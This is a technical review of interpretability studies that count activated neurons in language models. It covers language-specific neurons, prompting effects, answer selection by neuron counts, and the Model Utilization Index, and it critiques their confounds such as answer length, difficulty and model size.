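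Other work suggests that specialised neurons can be a sign of weakness. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selects neurons that are active mainly in one or a few languages. English has the fewest in every model, while some languages with little training data, such as Quechua, Swahili and Tamil, have very many in certain models. The paper suggests that English dominates training so much that its features are spread widely through the network. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Llama-3.1 has 1,492 neurons specific to Tibetan and 681 specific to Chinese, although Chinese is far more common in most training data. Languages in non-Latin scripts generally have more of these neurons, so the writing system seems to matter too.

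These papers define specialised neurons over large bodies of text rather than pairs of questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the 57% and 67%. The script could explain much of the difference between languages, though not differences between two question sets in the same language. This makes an average over six languages hard to interpret as a measure of ability.

Tracking the share during training, as proposed, could also mislead. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that three multilingual models first form separate representations for each language, which gradually merge into shared ones as training continues. If top neurons become shared in the same way, the specialised share could fall while the model improves.

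### Adding translations to a prompt

Another approach is to keep the question the same and change only the prompt. This removes the difference in topic that complicates the comparison of countries, although the model may still write a different answer. Several papers from 2024 did this with models that are now well behind the best ones.

When Mu and colleagues gave models a text together with translations of it into other languages, the models' own translations improved, while the share of neurons above zero at each generated token fell slightly from around 27%. They had expected the extra languages to activate more neurons, since the model might draw on knowledge connected with each language. With five extra languages, Qwen-14B's German-to-English score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, rose from 45.2 to 56.5.

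To see whether the extra languages or the extra information caused this, they tried several kinds of added text. The table shows their results for Qwen-14B translating from German to English. COMET is a trained model's estimate of translation quality.

| Text added to the German original | BLEU | COMET | Share of active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 89.6 | Baseline |
| German paraphrases | 40.4 | 89.0 | Higher |
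| German versions of several human translations | 46.6 | 90.0 | Higher still |
| Machine translations into other languages | 44.9 | 89.6 | Lower |
| Human translations into other languages | 56.3 | 91.1 | Lowest |

Prompts that improved the translation score could either raise or lower the share of activated neurons. Prompts with human translations into other languages lowered it, while prompts with several human versions in German raised it. The share seems to depend more on whether the prompt is multilingual than on how well the model translates.

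Their other tests are similarly mixed. On a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, BLOOMZ-176B had the following results.

| Prompt | Share of active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| With three translations | 4.3% | 82.0% |
| With five solved examples | 4.1% | 80.1% |
| With both | 3.9% | 81.2% |

All three additions lowered the share and raised accuracy, but the prompt with the lowest share was not the most accurate. In Qwen-14B fine-tuned for translation, adding five examples lowered the share from 28.1% to 27.8% and the COMET score from 89.5 to 89.3. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples from none to six on questions that require the model to use newly supplied facts. More examples improved scores but hardly changed the proportions of active and inactive neurons.

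The average share also doesn't show changes in which neurons are active. Mu and colleagues found that multilingual prompts made the most frequently used neurons active more often and the rest less often. They compare this to synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes connections it rarely uses, though a prompt doesn't remove any of the model's connections.

Counting only at generated tokens removed the direct effect of prompt length, but the generated text still differed between prompts. A better translation contains different words, and some words may activate fewer neurons than others. One could test this by having the model process the same reference translation after each prompt, so that the counted tokens are identical. If the share still fell, the prompt itself would be the likely cause.

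### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, gave the opposite result. *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2024) compared it with ordinary prompts on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic tasks, using Llama-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Both kinds of prompt included four solved examples, but only the chain-of-thought examples showed the steps.

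The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above zero. In the last 20 layers, they measured the activation range, which is the share of neurons that are active, and the activation intensity, which is the average value of those active neurons. Chain-of-thought prompts gave a wider range and a lower intensity, and the range widened most in the final layer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model retrieves more of the knowledge it learned in training.

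Length is an obvious alternative explanation. An ordinary answer in this experiment is a short phrase such as "The answer is 6", whereas a chain of thought can run to 300 tokens. The definition of the range doesn't specify how to combine activations across tokens. If a neuron counts when it is active at any token, longer text will have a wider range almost automatically. If the range is an average over tokens, length matters less, but the average for chain-of-thought prompts includes many ordinary words that the short answers don't contain.

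The lower intensity may not be separate evidence either. Suppose ten neurons are active with an average value of 2.0, and a longer text adds ten more with an average of 0.2. The range doubles and the intensity drops to 1.1, even though the original ten are as active as before.

Yang and colleagues used 50 questions from each dataset and did not report whether questions with a wider range were more likely to be answered correctly. Their results therefore show a difference between two prompt styles but do not link the neuron count to performance. Comparing only the tokens of the final answer, or replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of length.

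### Counting neurons for arithmetic

A count of all active neurons includes many that are unrelated to the task. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, looked for neurons connected with arithmetic reasoning in Llama-2-7B. They collected neurons with high values during arithmetic problems, looked up the tokens each one promotes, and had GPT-4 judge whether those tokens expressed a concept such as addition, division or logical connection. They found 113 "reasoning neurons", more than half of them for logical connectors such as "therefore".

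They then tried four short instructions on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Accuracy ranged from 4.47% for one that began "Take a deep breath" to 11.06% for "Break this down". It rose with the average value of the reasoning neurons while the model was writing, but not with the number of reasoning words in the output. This suggests that the neurons carry information that a simple word count misses. But with only four prompts, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1.

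Rai and Yao also tested seven longer prompts, each with eight solved examples. The full version contained correct equations and explanations, and each of the others changed one element of it. The researchers counted a neuron as active when its value was among the ten highest in its layer.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Total activations | Distinct reasoning neurons | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
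| Full version | 16.83% | 1,119 | 68 | 2.51 |
| No equations | 12.58% | 842 | 66 | 2.29 |
| No explanations in words | 13.41% | 783 | 58 | 2.62 |
| Addition only | 13.26% | 1,350 | 66 | 2.65 |
| Multiplication only | 13.13% | 1,051 | 58 | 2.17 |
| Wrong numbers as answers | 16.45% | 1,139 | 68 | 2.47 |
| Unrelated words as answers | 7.58% | 1,087 | 75 | 2.50 |

None of the three neuron measures tracks accuracy well across the seven prompts. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.12 with total activations, −0.34 with the number of distinct neurons and 0.05 with their average value. The negative correlation depends on a single prompt, which had the most distinct reasoning neurons and the lowest accuracy. Without that prompt, the correlation is 0.58.

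The average value also doesn't show the positive relation that appeared with the four short instructions. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since these measurements come from the prompt's tokens and the earlier ones from the model's output. Length is also a problem again, because removing the explanations makes the examples much shorter and leaves fewer tokens at which a neuron can be active.

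Rai and Yao attribute the lower accuracy with prompts that lack equations to fewer activations. Accuracy was also lower with prompts that use only addition, even though total activations rose, and they attribute this to a bias towards certain operations. Both explanations are plausible, but together they mean that low accuracy can occur with either few or many activations. Rai and Yao conclude that active reasoning neurons are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of reasoning.

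Which neurons were active was more informative than how many. At the positions where the answers differed, the prompt with wrong numbers shared 63% of its active neurons with the full version, and accuracy was nearly the same. The prompt with unrelated words shared only 15%, and accuracy fell by more than half. These are only two comparisons, and unrelated words would probably activate different neurons from numbers anyway, but they show that a model can process two prompts quite differently even when the counts of active neurons are similar.

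### Why the results don't carry over to other models

Within one model, a researcher can check whether two questions activate the same neuron. This allows the researcher to make paired comparisons, in which each question serves as its own control, and to measure overlap as well as totals. With enough questions and the controls described above, the researcher could determine whether a certain kind of input reliably changes the count and whether the count helps predict that model's performance.

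Neurons in different models don't correspond in this way. Neuron 500 in layer 10 of Llama-3-8B has no particular relation to neuron 500 in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, and one model may store a fact in a few neurons while another spreads it over many. The counting rule can also make counts differ between models. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, the number of culture-specific neurons is roughly proportional to model size because the method starts from the top 0.3% of all the model's neurons.

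The direction of a correlation can even reverse. Suppose two models answer the same three sets of questions, with these made-up results.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, activated neurons | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Model A, score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B, activated neurons | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Model B, score | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |

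Each model scores higher on question sets that activate more of its neurons, with a correlation of exactly 1. But on every set, Model B scores higher than Model A while activating fewer neurons. A positive correlation within one model therefore does not show that better models activate more neurons.

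## Comparing harder questions, and right and wrong answers

Even within one model, difficulty may also confound comparisons across questions. A model gets hard questions wrong more often, and it may write longer answers to them.

Chen and colleagues' (2026) method for choosing few-shot examples depends on such a correlation, which they checked on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with ten options each. They had models answer the questions one at a time and took the union count over the tokens of each answer. When they sorted the questions into ten bins by count, accuracy generally fell as the count rose, with a fitted slope of −0.0165. If the slope is per bin, as seems likely, the fitted drop from the first bin to the last is about 15 percentage points. They also divided the correctly and incorrectly answered questions into 50 bins each and found significantly higher counts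 for the incorrect ones (t = −3.57).

They report no control for answer length or difficulty. Length matters a great deal here because, as their formulas define it, the threshold rule selects the k highest contribution scores at every generated token, with k set to 6,000 or 8,000 for their main MMLU-Pro experiments. An answer of T tokens therefore gets kT selections, and

union count = kT(1 − s)

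where s is the share of selections that fall on a neuron already selected at an earlier token. One answer can have a higher count than another only if it is longer or repeats its neurons less. The number of neurons that are strongly active at any one token makes no difference.

Suppose a model answers easy questions in 100 tokens and gets 80% of them right, and answers an equal number of hard questions in 400 tokens and gets 20% right. Wrong answers would then average 340 tokens and right ones 160, so wrong answers would have much higher counts even if count and correctness were unrelated among questions of the same difficulty. MMLU-Pro also covers 14 disciplines, and a physics problem may need a long calculation while a history question needs only a sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence that wrong answers activate more neurons.

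The correlation became positive when they counted neurons for the examples in the prompt instead. They took 30 test questions and placed five solved examples before each, choosing examples that had activated more or fewer neurons when the model answered them on its own. Accuracy on the test questions rose with the examples' neuron count, with a correlation of 0.67 across 20 bins. They interpret a high count as a sign that the model is unsure about an example and can learn more from it. That is possible, but high-count examples may also be longer or come from different subjects. The 20 bins are also far from independent, since neighbouring sets share four of their five examples and every bin uses the same 30 questions.

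### Harder questions and sparser final states

A different measure seems to point the other way. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked at the last hidden state, which is the vector that leaves the network's final layer. They took it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and measured how much of its size was concentrated in a few entries:

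top-10% energy = (sum of squares of the largest 10% of entries) / (sum of squares of all entries)

A higher top-10% energy means a sparser state. If a vector has ten equal entries, its top-10% energy is 0.1. If one entry is 3 and the other nine are 1, its top-10% energy is 3²/(3² + 9 × 1²) = 9/18, or 0.5.

Qwen2.5-7B had sparser states on harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels. Top-10% energy and two other measures of concentration each had an absolute correlation with difficulty above 0.89. These correlations were probably calculated from the averages of the five levels, since Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as noisy for individual questions. With only five points, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.99.

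They also tested 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which have difficulty scores from about 1 to 10. The p-values for Qwen2.5-7B were below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce one that small. In two smaller models, the correlations between difficulty and top-10% energy were 0.13 and 0.27, and at layer 8 of the smallest, the correlation was slightly negative. So the pattern is real in the final layer, but difficulty explains only a small part of the variation between individual problems.

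Sparser states were also associated with lower accuracy on MATH-500, with a correlation of −0.915. This correlation is again across difficulty levels, so it mostly repeats the finding about difficulty. It doesn't show that a sparser state makes an error more likely among equally hard problems.

Prompt length could explain some of these results, but not all of them. Jin and colleagues also made questions harder by adding five or ten wrong options, or by extending the background text from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, and both changes lengthen the prompt. But in one test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they placed either a related sentence or a single random word before a simple question. The prompt with the random word was shorter but produced a sparser state, with a top-10% energy of 0.82 compared with 0.67. Jin and colleagues think the underlying factor is familiarity, and that models use fewer dimensions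 for inputs unlike their training data.

### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things, so harder questions can activate more neurons and still produce sparser states. Chen and colleagues counted distinct neurons over all the tokens of an answer. Jin and colleagues measured a single vector before the answer began, and its entries are not feed-forward neurons.

A count over many tokens can be high even if activity is concentrated at each token. Suppose an easy question activates the same 20 neurons equally at each of ten tokens, while a hard question activates only five neurons at each token, but a different five every time. The hard question has sparser activity at each token, but it activates 50 distinct neurons across the ten tokens, compared with 20 for the easy question. The rule in the few-shot study selects the same number of neurons at every token whatever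 their values, so it can't measure concentration.

The Model Utilization Index (MUI), which uses a pooled threshold, gives a third result. Cao and colleagues drew sets of 200, 400 and 600 problems from the full MATH benchmark and found that problems from the hardest level activated a smaller share of neurons than an even mixture of all five levels. They conclude that difficulty alone doesn't raise the index. But the mixture is probably more varied than a single level, and variety tends to raise the index because it counts every neuron activated by at least one question. A better test would compare the hardest level with the easiest, using equally varied sets of problems.

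### Sixty-four answers to the same question

The most direct way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the few-shot study's, compared such answers to test whether neuron activity can be used to identify the right ones.

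The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Think, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, to generate 64 answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model activated substantially fewer distinct neurons in correct answers than in incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that the model needs less trial and error when it succeeds, while when it fails it keeps changing strategy and activates new neurons each time.

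Differences in problem difficulty may affect the plots behind this finding. The paper doesn't state that it compares correct and incorrect answers within each problem. If it combined the answers to all problems, most of the incorrect ones would come from the hardest problems, so the plots would partly compare hard problems with easy ones.

The results for choosing answers avoid this problem. For each question, the fewest-neurons rule picks the one of 64 answers with the lowest union count. Chen and colleagues compare the rule's accuracy with the average accuracy of all 64 answers, which is the accuracy expected from choosing at random. Every question contributes one selected answer, so a higher score can't come from selecting easier questions.

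They applied the rule to complete answers and also to only the first 32 tokens of each. In the 32-token version, the model finishes only the selected answer and abandons the other 63. The table also shows majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. AIME here means 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Average of 64 | Fewest neurons after 32 tokens | Fewest neurons in full answer | Majority vote |
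|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think | AIME | 74.6% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think | GPQA | 66.3% | 67.7% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME | 70.6% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME | 51.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 59.2% | 63.1% | 60.6% | 61.1% |

The rule does at least as well as random choice in every row, although majority voting usually does better. The differences are fairly small. For Qwen3-4B-Think on AIME, the early rule solved 48 of the 60 problems, and random choice would solve about 45 on average. The standard deviation for random choice is at most √(60 × 0.746 × 0.254), or 3.4 problems, and is lower if some problems are much easier than others. So a lead of about three problems could be luck.

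The three models together give better evidence. On AIME, the early rule solved about 13 more problems out of 180 than random choice. The standard deviation for that total is at most 6.2, so the lead is at least two standard deviations. The pattern is probably not just chance, though it comes from three related models on one set of problems. On the mathematics and science questions, choosing the answer with the most activated neurons also gave much lower accuracy than choosing the one with the fewest.

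### Coding problems

The advantage shrinks or reverses on coding problems. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same three models on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. With complete answers, the fewest-neurons rule scored below the average of the 64 answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-4B-Think on HumanEval, for example, it scored 92.7%, while the average was 96.0%.

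Using only the first 32 tokens, it beat the average in five of the nine cases, with a 7.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench. Small differences mean little, because the average itself varies between the paper's two sets of results. For this model and benchmark, it is 61.9% in one and 58.7% in the other.

Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that coding might differ because there are many valid ways to write the same program, and because programming needs a wide range of knowledge about languages and libraries, so a good answer may have to activate more neurons. Both explanations are plausible, but Chen and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results. The second resembles Ying and colleagues' proposal, made for cultural questions, that more activated neurons mean more knowledge in use. If a low count is a good sign in mathematics and a neutral or bad one in coding, someone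 using the count would need to know in advance which kind of task they had.

Answer length is another possible explanation. A long answer to a mathematics problem may mean that the model got stuck, while a very short program may have left out a case that the tests check. Choosing answers with low counts would then help in mathematics and hurt in coding, even if the count only measured length. This would fit with the rule doing worse on complete coding answers, whose lengths vary, than on their first 32 tokens.

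### Controlling for answer length

The threshold selects 500 neurons at every token, so longer answers will tend to have higher counts. If incorrect answers to AIME problems tend to be longer, length alone will tend to raise their counts.

Chen and colleagues (2025) reply that the gap also appears when answers are compared at the same token position. In their plot of distinct neurons against tokens written so far, correct answers had fewer neurons throughout. This is a good response to the simplest version of the objection, since all answers compared at token 1,000 are the same length up to that point. It is less convincing at later positions, where short answers have ended and only long correct and incorrect ones remain. Difficulty could also produce the gap if the plot combines answers to different problems.

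The selection after 32 tokens is stronger evidence because it fixes both the question and the number of tokens. Each opening gets 500 × 32 = 16,000 neuron selections, so the counts can differ only through repetition. On AIME, the early rule beat the average by 5.4, 6.1 and 10.0 points for the three models, compared with 10.4, 4.4 and 10.0 points for the full-answer rule. Most of the gain therefore remains when length can't directly affect the count, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

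An opening with few distinct neurons could still be a sign that the rest of the answer will be short, and token counts give some indication of this. Chen and colleagues compared the early fewest-neurons rule with three other rules that also start from 64 openings of 32 tokens. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fewest-neurons rule never used more tokens than any of the others and usually used fewer, so the answers it selected must have been relatively short.

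But short answers don't seem to explain the result for Qwen3-4B-Think on AIME, where the selected answers were more accurate but apparently longer than average. The early rule used about 1.2 million tokens, including 0.12 million for the openings. That leaves about 1.1 million for the selected answers, or 18,000 per problem, compared with about 14,000 for the average answer.

In the full-answer results, however, length could explain some of the improvement from 74.6% to 85.0%. The tables don't show how much, because they don't include a rule that simply selects the shortest of the 64 answers. If the shortest answer were right 85% of the time, there would be no need to record neurons, which Chen and colleagues note takes substantial disk space and memory. If it were right only 76% of the time, the case for the count would be much stronger. The 64 answers already exist, so this comparison would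 take almost no extra computation.

Later stopping points didn't reliably improve the choice of answer. Chen and colleagues tried positions from 32 to 16,384 tokens and suggest that later activations add noise that hides an early signal. In one of their examples, accuracy rose from 85.0% with the full answer to 86.7% when they stopped at token 4,096, but this is a difference of one AIME problem.

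### Which neurons the answers have in common

The three other rules ignore the size of the count and look at which neurons different answers activate. Together with the fewest-neurons rule, they make up what Chen and colleagues call neuron agreement decoding. They measure the similarity of two answers with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two answers is the number of neurons that both activate, divided by the number that at least one activates. If two answers each activate 10,000 neurons and have 6,000 in common, their similarity is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43.

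One version selects the answer with the greatest total similarity to its nearest neighbours. Another compares each answer with all the others, and a third finds the largest cluster and selects the answer at its centre. All three rely on the idea behind majority voting, that right answers tend to agree while wrong ones differ from each other. Unlike majority voting, they don't need final answers that can be compared directly, so they also work for programs.

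The nearest-neighbour version reached 85.0% on AIME for Qwen3-4B-Think and 78.3% for R1-Qwen3-8B, close to or level with majority voting. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it reached 55.0%, compared with 66.7% for majority voting, a gap of seven problems. The paper's claim that neuron agreement decoding matches majority voting is therefore too strong for this model.

Length also affects agreement. If one answer activates 10,000 neurons and another 20,000, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the second set contains all of the first. Unusually long or short answers therefore look like outliers, and the rules tend to favour answers of typical length. Comparing the openings removes most of this effect. When it compared openings on AIME, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 80.0%, 78.4% and 55.0% for the three models, so two of its three results hardly changed.

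### Why the MUI test found no difference

Cao and colleagues had already compared correct and incorrect answers and found no significant difference in the share of neurons activated. They sampled equal numbers of each, so that sample size would not affect the combined set of activated neurons, and compared the shares using a Mann-Whitney test. The result was the same for seven models on seven benchmarks, and for sparse autoencoder features in two models. They took this as support for the MUI, since an index of effort should not depend on whether the effort succeeds.

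Yixin Cao co-wrote both papers, and Chen and colleagues (2025) took their definition of an activated neuron from the earlier one. The most likely reason for the different results is the threshold, although neither paper tests this directly. Cao and colleagues use a pooled threshold, which caps the number of activated neurons. A wrong answer that keeps changing strategy can't exceed that cap, so any difference like the one Chen and colleagues describe would largely disappear.

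An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this inference. In addition to their per-token threshold, they capped the number of contribution scores kept across the whole answer, keeping only the highest. The counts for correct and incorrect answers overlapped most with a cap of 2,000 scores, less with 200,000, and least with no cap. Even 200,000 is a tight limit, because an average AIME answer from this model has about 14,000 tokens, for which the per-token threshold selects around 7 million scores.

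Chen and colleagues think a tight cap keeps only the main line of reasoning and loses the finer details that distinguish good answers from bad ones. Differences in length would also produce this pattern, because a tight cap gives long and short answers the same number of places and removing it lets long answers have more. Repeating the experiment on the first 32 tokens would help separate the two explanations, because a cap could then lose details but could not hide differences in length.

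The two tests differ in other ways too. Cao and colleagues had each model answer every question once, so their correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. They also counted the neurons activated in any of many answers, so the count depends on how varied those answers were. As with their test of length, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest difference. Applying both thresholds to the same 64 answers would remove most of these differences between the tests.

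### Whether the count adds anything to entropy

Even if the count does predict correctness, it might only be measuring the model's uncertainty. At each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Entropy is much easier to obtain than neuron activations, since the model has to compute the probabilities anyway.

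Chen and colleagues (2025) divided answers into chunks of 32 tokens and compared the number of activated neurons in each chunk with the chunk's average entropy. The number rose with entropy and fell with self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its choice of tokens. Both correlations were significant, and length can't explain them because the chunks are equally long.

One plausible reason is that the count and the entropy both reflect how much new material the answer contains. When a model copies an equation from one line to the next, it can easily predict each token and probably activates many of the same neurons again. The next token is harder to predict when the model tries a new approach, and more of the neurons it activates are ones it hasn't already used in the answer.

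Chen and colleagues argue that neurons contain more information than entropy. They made a map that places answers with similar sets of activated neurons close together, and found that answers in the same cluster could have quite different entropies. This is reasonable evidence that it matters which neurons are active. But it doesn't show that the number of active neurons adds information beyond entropy, because a count doesn't record which neurons are active.

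Showing that the neuron count adds information beyond entropy would require comparing the two on the same answers. The paper discusses earlier methods that select answers by entropy or self-certainty, but its tables don't include a rule that picks the lowest-entropy answer. One could add such a rule, or fit a model that predicts correctness from entropy and length within each question and check whether adding the neuron count improves its predictions on new questions. If picking the answer with the fewest activated neurons still worked among answers with nearly equal entropy, the count would be providing information that entropy doesn't.

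Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison in their few-shot study, where they used both measures to choose examples for a prompt. With Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, examples chosen with their neuron-based method gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for the examples with the highest entropy and 41.2% for random ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three figures were 32.7%, 31.7% and 32.5%, so the neuron-based method barely beat random choice.

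Their method also groups examples by which neurons they activate, and a weight sets how much the number of activated neurons matters when choosing from each group. For Qwen3-4B, average performance across the three datasets was highest when that weight was zero, so the count doesn't seem to have helped. For Qwen3-8B, weighting the count and closeness to the centre of the group equally worked best, and using the count alone caused a sharp drop in performance.

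## Comparing different models, and the problem of size

The comparisons so far were mostly within one model, but the Model Utilization Index (MUI) is mainly a tool for comparing different models. It is the share of a model's neurons that activate on at least one question in a benchmark. Cao and colleagues calculated it on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Most of their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also used a fourth family, OLMo, to follow one model through training.

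### The Utility Law as a formula

To get one curve for all the models, Cao and colleagues combined six of the benchmarks, leaving out MMLU because of the cost of running the DeepSeek models on it. They plotted each model's activated share against its score and fitted

MUI = −3.534 ln(P) + 26.049

where P is the score in percent and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a share of 14.7% for a score of 25 and 12.2% for a score of 50, so each doubling of the score lowers the share by about 2.45 percentage points. For a perfect score, it gives 26.049 − 3.534 × 4.605, or about 9.77%.

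Cao and colleagues suggest that this possible lower limit could guide training. But the curve has no minimum, since it is still falling at 100, the highest possible score. As the score approaches zero, the formula gives shares that grow without limit, although a share can't exceed 100%. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that evaluation becomes meaningless at very low scores. A simpler explanation is that a logarithm happens to fit the middle of the range well and shouldn't be extended to either end.

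### Low share as spare capacity

The argument for treating a low share as a strength is based on the idea that a trained model's abilities are stored in its neurons. If two models get the same score in arithmetic and one uses half as many of its neurons, that model should have more neurons left for other tasks. A model that has learned a general method might also reuse the same neurons on every problem, while one that has memorised many patterns would need different neurons for different problems. A low share would then predict better performance on questions outside the benchmark.

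This is a reasonable hypothesis, but some of the neurons that a benchmark doesn't activate may do very little on any input, so they aren't necessarily available for other tasks. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied a similar question about layers and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for the depth at which a model's layers stop building new features and mostly reinforce existing ones. In Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this depth was a fairly stable fraction of the total. They treat the remaining layers as unused capacity, not as a sign of ability.

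Two models in Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether a lower share means more ability in reserve. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B score almost the same on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark (84.5 and 84.7), but their shares are 2.3% and 5.3%. If a lower share does mean more in reserve, the 7B model should do better on the other benchmarks. It does better on three of them, by one to three points, but the 14B model does clearly better on ARC-Challenge (91.5 compared with 86.8) and MMLU (77.2 compared with 71.3), and slightly better on MBPP. One pair can't settle the question, but a large difference in share predicted very little here.

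### How well the law fits each benchmark

The published scores and shares also allow a separate check of each benchmark. The middle column below gives the correlation between the share and the logarithm of the score for six general-purpose models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The last column adds the four larger general-purpose models in the same results, the 13B versions of Vicuna and Llama-2 and the 14B versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5.

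| Benchmark | Six models of 7B to 9B | With four models of 13B or 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.94 | −0.55 |
| MATH | −0.86 | −0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.82 | −0.07 |
| HumanEval | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| MBPP | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| BIG-bench Hard | −0.53 | 0.13 |
| MMLU | −0.73 | 0.00 |

Among the six smaller models, the law holds well in mathematics and science. It has almost no support in coding, where scores are only weakly related to the share of activated neurons. With only six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only three of the seven benchmarks meet that threshold: GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge.

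With the larger models added, only GSM8K still has a clear negative correlation, and it is much weaker than before. Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe their results for larger models as "basically consistent with our claims".

The combined law has the same problem. If every question counts equally, Qwen2.5-14B averages about 67 on the six benchmarks, and the formula gives 11.2% as the share of neurons activated at that score. But BIG-bench Hard alone activates 13.2% of the model's neurons, so the share over all six must be at least that high. The formula gives 13.2% for a model that scores about 38.

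### Pairs of different sizes

An obvious explanation is that the index depends on model size. The next table compares five pairs on GSM8K. The total number of neurons is the number of layers times the width of the hidden layer. Multiplying this total by the share of neurons activated gives approximately how many were activated.

| Pair | Layers × width | Score | Activated share | Neurons activated |
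|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 13B | 32 × 11,008 and 40 × 13,824 | 25.8 and 36.2 | 4.3% and 4.1% | 15,100 and 22,700 |
| Vicuna, 7B and 13B | Same as Llama-2 | 11.9 and 22.4 | 6.0% and 4.6% | 21,100 and 25,400 |
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 14B | 32 × 11,008 and 40 × 13,696 | 58.7 and 70.7 | 3.7% and 5.4% | 13,000 and 29,600 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 28 × 18,944 and 48 × 13,824 | 84.5 and 84.7 | 2.3% and 5.3% | 12,200 and 35,200 |
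| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 14B | Same as Qwen2.5 | 79.6 and 86.3 | 4.3% and 4.5% | 22,800 and 29,900 |

The Llama-2 dimensions come from *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), which lists them for Code Llama, a family built on the same architecture. Qwen's configuration file gives the shape of Qwen1.5-14B. For Qwen1.5-7B, *Performance Law of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a width of 11,008 and 28 layers, but the correct number of layers is probably 32. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives 32 for the previous version, and *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same depth for both versions.

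Width and depth do not explain how the share of activated neurons changes with model size. Qwen1.5-7B has the same width and depth as Llama-2-7B, and Qwen1.5-14B nearly matches Llama-2-13B. Yet the share rises by nearly half from the smaller Qwen1.5 model to the larger one, while it falls slightly in Llama-2. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Coder uses the same architecture as Qwen2.5 (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024), but the share hardly changes with size in the coding models and more than doubles in the general models.

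The other benchmarks show the same pattern. The larger Qwen1.5 model has both a higher score and a higher share on all seven, the opposite of what the law predicts. Both larger Llama-family models fit the law, with lower or equal shares on almost every benchmark and generally higher scores.

The shares of the Qwen models also fall into two groups. On MMLU, Qwen1.5-14B, Qwen2.5-14B and both coding models have shares between 31% and 34%, while Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B have shares between 17% and 21%. Neither size nor ability explains the split, but differences in training might, as might differences in how the models word their answers or in how the researchers ran the calculation. Having every model process the same written answers would rule out any effect of wording.

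### Why dividing by total neurons does not remove size

Although shape doesn't explain these pairs, size can still affect the index in other comparisons. Dividing by the total number of neurons would remove the effect of size if larger models activated proportionally more neurons on the same questions, but there is no strong reason to expect this. If arithmetic took 12,000 neurons in any model, that would be 3.4% of Llama-2-7B but only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 50% more neurons even though both are labelled 7B. Qwen2.5-7B would then look more efficient just because it has more neurons.

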